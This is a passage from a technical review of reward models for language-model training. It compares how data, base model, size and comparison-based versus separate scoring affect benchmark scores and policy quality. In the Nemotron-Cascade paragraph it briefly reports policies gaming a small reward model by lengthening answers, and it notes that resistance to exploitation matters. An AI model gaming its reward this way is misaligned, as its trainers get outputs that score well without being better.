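| Data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: Skywork's first collection to its second | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Starting network with Skywork's second collection: Qwen3-8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Starting network with Tulu and Skywork data: Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning | 64.9 | 72.8 |
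| Size with Tulu and Skywork data: Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B to 70B | 72.8 | 76.1 |

The new data made the largest difference, 11 points. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of which passed a selection process combining human supervision with language-model judges. The paper reports that its 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks, and that a 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

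The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on Skywork data instead of Tulu data, its Focus score rose from 71.3 to 93.7, but its Factuality score fell from 74.3 to 62.9. In maths, the starting network mattered more. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9. The number of epochs can also matter. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best models for two epochs, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

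These differences are larger than most differences between designs. In the direct test on HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, the best regression and Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch were 0.3 points apart on the first RewardBench. One exception is the matched test by Dong and colleagues, where reading two responses together raised the score on reasoning by 8 points.

Many papers that compare reward model designs don't control for model size, model family, or training data. *RightDiff* (2026) compares a new generative reward model with four scalar ones that range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, come from different model families, and were trained on different datasets. Readers can't tell how much of a lead over such baselines comes from the design.

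A reward model's size may matter more for training policies than for benchmark scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the largest produced the policy with the best style-controlled Arena Hard scores. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model mainly made the policy's answers longer. The larger model also improved competition mathematics results by about 3% but made almost no difference to code. Higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better policies, and resistance to exploitation mattered more.

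### Scores and comparisons in policy training in 2026

*MatrixReward* (2026) includes one of the few recent tests in which the main difference is whether the judge compares responses or scores them separately. The method judges responses against a rubric of several criteria written for each prompt, then combines the judgements into a reward. Policies trained with comparisons averaged 63.02 on four open-ended writing benchmarks, compared with 57.86 for a version that scored each response separately on the same kind of rubric.

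This is substantial evidence for comparison, but it comes from a judge that follows a written rubric, not from a trained scalar head. Such judges often give tied scores when they rate responses separately, so a scalar reward model might have trailed comparison by less. *RRC* (2026) also builds rewards from generative reward models' rankings rather than scores, and reports more accurate and reliable training signals on six benchmarks.

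Other developers train the reward model on comparisons but train the policy on scores given to each output separately. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for image generation. It avoids comparisons in policy training for the usual reasons: they are prone to position bias, take more compute and depend on the choice of opponent.

A more elaborate reward model's extra accuracy may also have little effect on the policy. *SHE* (2025) trained a model to judge the relevance of shopping search results. Using a scalar reward model raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 77.04 to 77.31, and using a generative one raised it to 77.66. With 13,000 test samples, the 0.35-point difference between the two reward models is about the size of the sampling error.

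Scalar models are still used in practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with a length penalty. Its developers tracked the reward on separate Arena Hard prompts during training. They found that the choice of training prompts could itself harm the policy, since training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably weakened its coding.
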